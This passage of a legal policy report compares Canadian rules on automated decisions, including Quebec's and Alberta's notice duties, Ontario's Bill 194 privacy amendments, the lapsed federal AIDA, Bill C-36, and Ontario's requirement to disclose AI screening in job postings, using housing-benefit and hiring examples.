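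Businesses have almost identical duties under section 12.1 of the *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (LégisQuébec, 1993). That Act does name a breach of its automated-decision rule as grounds for an administrative penalty, which can reach $10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

Annulment may be the most useful remedy for the housing applicant. Under EDSTA the refusal would stand, but a Quebec court can void a refusal that relied on the wrong income figure. The city can defeat the claim by showing that it would have refused even with the correct figure, and the remedy isn't available if the program offers an appeal that could deal with the problem. The outcome is less clear if the data is accurate and the city only failed to send the notice. The applicant would then have to argue that the missing notice made the use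 of the information unlawful.

Quebec's Access Act also prevails over a later statute unless that statute expressly says otherwise, whereas EDSTA gives way to other laws.

### Ontario's 2025 privacy amendments

The main changes that Schedule 2 of Bill 194 made to FIPPA took effect on 1 July 2025:

- **Privacy impact assessments:** Before collecting personal information, an institution must generally prepare a written assessment. It covers matters such as the purpose of the collection, the legal authority for it, who will have access, and the safeguards.
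- **Breach reporting:** An institution must notify the IPC and the people affected when a privacy breach creates a real risk of significant harm.
- **IPC powers:** The IPC can review how an institution handles personal information, including after a complaint, and order it to change or stop a practice.

These are improvements, but Schedule 2 did not give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. It also did not require institutions to tell people that software had decided their case, or to let them give their views to someone who could review the decision. The breach rules don't provide these protections either, because they cover information that is stolen, lost, or used or disclosed without authority. A scoring error that denied housing support to a thousand eligible people would not normally count as a breach.

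The impact assessment is more relevant, although it focuses more on the information than on the decision. A ministry would have to explain why it needed applicants' income data and how it would protect that data, but it could do so thoroughly without testing whether the scores were accurate or fair. The trigger for an assessment is also poorly suited to AI, because a ministry that replaced its scoring software but kept collecting the same information for the same purpose might not need a new assessment.

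Quebec ties its privacy assessment more closely to the technology. The Gouvernement du Québec guide tells public bodies to assess privacy and consult their internal privacy committee when they develop a system for automated decisions. It also recommends an algorithmic impact analysis to avoid bias. The province's AI principles for public bodies list the privacy assessment among existing legal duties that apply to AI projects.

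FIPPA's older provisions let people request the personal information that an institution holds about them and ask for corrections. An applicant could probably obtain a recorded score this way. However, access rights apply mainly to records that already exist. If the software stored only a final number, the ministry would not have to work out and explain which factors produced it.

Schedule 2 amended only FIPPA, which covers ministries, provincial agencies, hospitals, colleges and universities. Bill 194 did not change the Municipal Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act, which covers municipalities, school boards, police service boards, public libraries and the district boards that manage social services in much of northern Ontario. Municipalities and those district boards administer social housing in the province, so Bill 194's privacy reforms do not apply to the bodies most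 likely to run the housing program. The applicant can still ask the city for records and corrections under the municipal statute, but Bill 194 did not require the city to prepare a privacy impact assessment or report a serious breach.

### Alberta's notice duty

Alberta's Protection of Privacy Act, which took effect in June 2025, requires a public body that collects personal information directly from someone to tell them if it intends to put that information into an automated system that generates content or makes decisions, recommendations or predictions. The duty covers municipalities and, unlike Quebec's, doesn't depend on how much a human contributes to the final decision. A city would have to give notice in all three versions of the housing program, including the one where a caseworker studies each file. It would have to do so when it collects the applicant's information, which is earlier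 than Quebec requires. But the Act's notice doesn't entitle a refused applicant to the reasons for their score or a meeting with someone who can change the result.

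## Rules for private organizations and employers: the failed federal AI act and Ontario's job-posting disclosure

Public bodies often buy their AI from private companies, so a rule for those companies could protect applicants before a city or ministry signs a contract. The federal government proposed such a rule in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), Part 3 of Bill C-27, which was introduced in June 2022 and lapsed without passing in January 2025. Ontario has enacted a much narrower rule. Since 1 January 2026, many employers, including some cities and hospitals, have had to disclose in job postings any use of AI to choose among applicants.

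### What AIDA would have required

Parliament has no general power over AI, so AIDA relied largely on the federal trade power. Its main duties applied to anyone who designed, developed, supplied or ran AI systems in the course of international or interprovincial trade. AIDA defined an AI system broadly, as one that processes data about human activities "autonomously or partly autonomously" using machine learning "or another technique", according to the text quoted by the law firm AHBL. Unlike Ontario's definition, AIDA's didn't require the system to infer anything.

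Anyone responsible for an AI system had to assess whether it was "high-impact". If it was, the bill added further duties, which varied with the company's role:

1. Identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output.
2. Monitor whether those measures were working.
3. Publish a plain-language description of the system, including its uses and the measures against risk.
4. Notify the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

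Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a marked-up copy of that part of the bill, lists three kinds of harm: physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to their property, and economic loss. A housing applicant who wrongly lost $400 a month would have suffered economic loss.

Under AIDA, a company that breached its duties could have been fined up to $10 million or 3 percent of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum would have been $30 million for a vendor with $1 billion in revenue, and $10 million, or half a year's revenue, for one with $20 million. AIDA would have created separate offences for the worst conduct, such as knowingly supplying a system that was likely to cause serious harm and did cause it. Fines for those offences would have gone up to $25 million or 5 percent of revenue, and individuals could have gone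 to prison.

### Why AIDA would not have replaced the public-sector rules

Section 3 of AIDA excluded federal government institutions, so departments would still have needed the Federal Directive. The bill did not exclude cities by name, but its main duties would probably not have covered a city's own use of the software to decide who gets a housing benefit, because a city doing that is not usually engaged in interprovincial trade.

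If a company in British Columbia had sold the housing software to cities across Canada, and the software counted as high-impact, AIDA would have required the company to look for bias, reduce the risks and publish a description of the software. That could have made the scores more accurate, and an Ontario applicant who knew the company's name could have read the description. But AIDA would not have entitled the applicant to a notice, the reasons for their score or a review of the refusal, and it had no complaint procedure for individuals. Ontario would still have needed EDSTA, or something like it, to regulate what the city did with the scores.

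### The dispute over "high-impact" systems

As tabled, AIDA defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria "established in regulations", but there were no regulations. During debate, one MP asked, "When will we know what the bill means?", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. EDSTA has a wider gap because it leaves cabinet to decide both which systems are covered and who owes the duties, whereas AIDA identified who owed them.

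The government first answered that the details needed time and consultation. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* called the bill "the first step towards a new regulatory system". The government planned to spend about two years after royal assent consulting on and drafting the first regulations. This makes some sense, for the same reasons that apply to EDSTA. But the government was asking MPs to vote on large fines without knowing which companies might have to pay them.

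Its second answer was better. On 28 November 2023, according to Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023), François-Philippe Champagne gave the House industry committee the text of the government's amendments. The letter from the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) grouped them into five areas, including general-purpose systems and the division of duties among companies that build, supply and run the same AI. The amendments also replaced the undefined criteria with a schedule of seven classes. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into a class:

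- Employment decisions, including recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal
- Decisions about whether someone receives a service, what kind, at what cost and how soon
- Biometric identification, except to confirm a person's identity with their consent, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind
- Moderating or ranking content on search engines and social media
- Health care and emergency services, apart from certain medical-device uses
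- Decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them
- Assistance to police officers in law enforcement

The housing software would have fallen under the services class, and software that ranks job applicants under the employment class. Vendors could have told from the schedule whether to expect duties, though cabinet could still have changed the list by regulation. The classes for courts and police look odd in a law based on trade. They would probably have mattered more to the companies selling the software than to the public bodies using it.

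Critics also objected to who would enforce the law. According to Blakes, another law firm, AIDA would have created an AI and Data Commissioner to help the minister enforce it. Under the original text, the commissioner would have been a senior official in the minister's department, which also promotes the AI industry. The 2023 amendments were supposed to strengthen the commissioner's role. More powers would have made the commissioner more effective, but no more independent of a minister who wanted the industry to grow.

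Critics also complained that AIDA defined harm only as harm to individuals, so it could miss damage that was small for each person but large for a community. The act's duty to reduce biased output partly addressed this concern by covering discrimination on grounds such as race or sex, but it may not have covered software that was equally unreliable for everyone.

The committee never finished its work on Bill C-27, which died in January 2025 when prorogation ended the parliamentary session and the government bills still before it. DLA Piper (2026) notes that this left Canada without broad federal AI regulation and delayed federal privacy law reform for a second time.

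### Bill C-36 and automated decisions by businesses

The federal government has since revived the privacy part of Bill C-27 without the AI part. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. It would replace the current federal privacy rules for businesses, which are in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) counts it as the third attempt in six years.

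Bill C-36 contains no AI statute, but Gowling WLG points out that it addresses automated decision-making. Businesses would have to describe in general terms the automated decision systems they use and, on request, explain a significant decision to the person affected. The top penalties use the same figures as AIDA's: $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, and $25 million or 5 percent for certain offences. Quebec businesses must already explain exclusively automated decisions under section 12.1 of the province's private-sector act.

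This would help someone rejected for an apartment by a private landlord's software, because renting out apartments is a commercial activity, but not the applicant for a city housing benefit. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) explains that the bill, like PIPEDA, covers personal information that organizations handle in the course of commercial activities. Its rules on employee information apply only to federally regulated businesses, such as banks and airlines, so most people applying for jobs in Ontario would get no explanation of an AI-assisted rejection under the bill.

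Bill C-36 is not yet law. The Parliament of Canada's record, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), showed it awaiting second-reading debate in late July, and it had moved no further by late August. MPs were due back on 21 September, but there is no sign that the bill had advanced by early December. A separate bill, C-34, which would ban social media accounts for people under 16, was already at committee by 5 November, according to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). There is also no sign that the July 2026 federal consultation on AI transparency has led to a binding rule.

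### Ontario's job-posting rule

Ontario addressed a much smaller problem. The Working for Workers Four Act, 2024 added section 8.4 to the *Employment Standards Act, 2000* (ESA), the province's main law on pay and working conditions. An employer who publicly advertises a job and uses AI "to screen, assess or select applicants" must disclose that use in the posting. HR Insider quotes a government consultation paper that described the purpose as "to strengthen transparency for job seekers", given the unanswered ethical, legal and privacy questions about these tools.

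Section 8.4 also needed a regulation, but mainly for its definitions, because the statute itself sets out who owes the duty and what they must do. The Government of Ontario's *Rules and Exemptions re Job Postings* (O. Reg. 476/24, 2024) defined the remaining terms and exempted small employers. The section and the regulation both took effect on 1 January 2026.

The exemption covers employers with fewer than 25 employees on the day the posting goes up. The Ontario labour ministry's guide, *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings*, says to count people instead of full-time equivalents. A garden centre with 10 full-time staff and 15 people who work only on Saturdays has 25 employees, so the rule applies. Employees on leave and staff at the employer's other Ontario locations also count.

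A publicly advertised job posting is one that the employer, or someone acting for it, advertises to the general public for a specific position. A "help wanted" sign that names no position doesn't count, and neither does a posting open only to existing employees. The regulation also excludes jobs performed outside Ontario, and jobs performed partly outside Ontario unless the work outside the province continues work done in it.

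### Which hiring software counts

The regulation uses the same inference test for AI as EDSTA. Software that learned from past hires which résumés to favour meets that test. A filter that rejects every application without a driver's licence number probably doesn't, because it only checks whether a field is empty. The ministry's guide says the definition covers both simple and complex systems, and that whether a system qualifies depends on the facts of each case.

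The words "screen, assess or select" cover software that doesn't make the final choice, so an employer can't avoid the duty by having a manager approve the shortlist. This threshold is much lower than Quebec's, which requires an exclusively automated decision. Ontario's wording also covers a manager who pastes 60 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best five. That may be the easiest way to break the rule by accident, since the human resources office might not know the manager did it.

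The rule does not cover using AI to write the posting or schedule interviews. It probably does not cover a tool that transcribes interviews either, unless the tool also rates the answers.

The rule works less well when plans change. Suppose an employer expects 50 applications, receives 900 and only then decides to use AI. Section 8.4 doesn't specify whether the employer must correct the posting or contact people who have already applied. Correcting the posting would do little for those applicants, because few people reread a posting after they apply.

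### What the posting can leave out

One sentence is enough. According to the ministry's guide, the employer can simply state that it uses AI to screen, assess or select applicants, without describing the system or how it uses it. The posting therefore need not reveal:

- The name of the product or its vendor
- The information that the software considers, or how much weight it gives each factor
- Whether a person reads the applications that the software ranks low
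- Whether anyone has tested the software for bias

Section 8.4 gives applicants no right to opt out, receive an explanation or get a human review. The disclosure may not be in the main text of the posting. The guide treats information on a linked website as part of the posting, so an employer could argue that a statement on its general careers page is sufficient, although most applicants would be less likely to see it there.

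Another new duty requires employers to tell interviewees, within 45 days of their last interview, whether a hiring decision has been made. It doesn't cover preliminary screening, where employers mostly use ranking software, so an applicant whom the software rejects at that stage may never hear back.

### Records and enforcement

Employers must keep a copy of each posting and any related application form for three years after the posting is no longer public. They must also keep earlier versions and the contents of linked pages. An inspector could tell from these records whether the posting mentioned AI but not whether the employer used any, so proving a breach could require evidence from the vendor or staff.

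The labour ministry enforces the rule and accepts reports by email. It can issue a compliance order or a notice of contravention with a monetary penalty, or prosecute. On conviction, a corporation faces a fine of up to $100,000 for a first offence, $250,000 for a second and $500,000 after that. An individual faces a fine of up to $100,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. EDSTA has no comparable penalties. But none of the ministry's measures requires an employer to reconsider a rejected applicant.

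The ministry's guide gives no figures for reports, inspections or penalties, so readers can't tell from it how many employers comply. Applicants would struggle to spot a breach, since a posting with no statement looks the same whether the employer uses no AI or uses it without disclosing it.

### Which public employers must disclose

The ESA applies to public and private employers unless it makes an exception, and it makes none for municipalities or hospitals. Section 3.1 also binds the Crown (here, the provincial government). However, the Government of Ontario's *When Work Deemed to Be Performed, Exemptions and Special Rules* (2001) exempts the Crown, its agencies, and bodies whose members are all Crown appointees from most of the Act. The parts that still apply to them do not include the part on job postings. The ministry's guide confirms the exemption.

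| Employer | Must it disclose AI in a public job posting? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| City with 400 staff | Yes | The ESA has no exception for municipalities |
| Township with 20 staff | No | Fewer than 25 employees |
| Hospital with 25 or more staff | Yes, in general | Exempt only if it is a Crown agency or the Crown appoints all its members |
| Ontario ministry | No | Exempt by regulation |
| Bank or federal department | No | Federal law governs the employment relationship |

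There are also exceptions for certain jobs. For instance, most of the ESA doesn't apply to police officers, so a city police service could probably advertise for constables, but not office clerks, without mentioning AI.

Some exempt employers have duties under other rules. The Federal Directive has covered hiring by federal departments since 2023. The Ontario Directive requires ministries to disclose AI use in decisions that directly affect the public. An outside job applicant could arguably rely on this requirement if hiring counts as part of delivering a program or service.

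### A city that ranks its job applicants

Suppose a city with 400 staff advertises a job for a housing program caseworker on its website. It receives 250 applications and ranks them with software trained on past employees' files. A manager reads the top 20, interviews six people and hires one.

The city is large enough for the rule to apply, the posting is public and for a specific position, and the software infers each applicant's rank from patterns in old files. The software assesses all 250 applicants and, because the manager stops at number 20, screens out the other 230. The city must therefore state in the posting that it uses AI, even though a person makes the final choice. If a recruiting firm ran the software, the city would still be responsible for the disclosure.

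The applicant ranked 21st would know from the posting that the city used AI, but not that she missed the cut by one place or that the software marked her down for a two-year gap in her résumé. If she took those two years off to care for a child, she might have a discrimination claim, and the AI disclosure at least gives her a reason to ask the city for her records. In Quebec, she could probably also ask a city for the main factors behind the result, because no human considered her application.

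If the same city uses AI to score people who apply for the housing benefit, EDSTA does not require it to tell them, because cabinet has not prescribed municipalities or benefit decisions. People who apply for jobs in the city's housing office do have a right to know that AI is involved.
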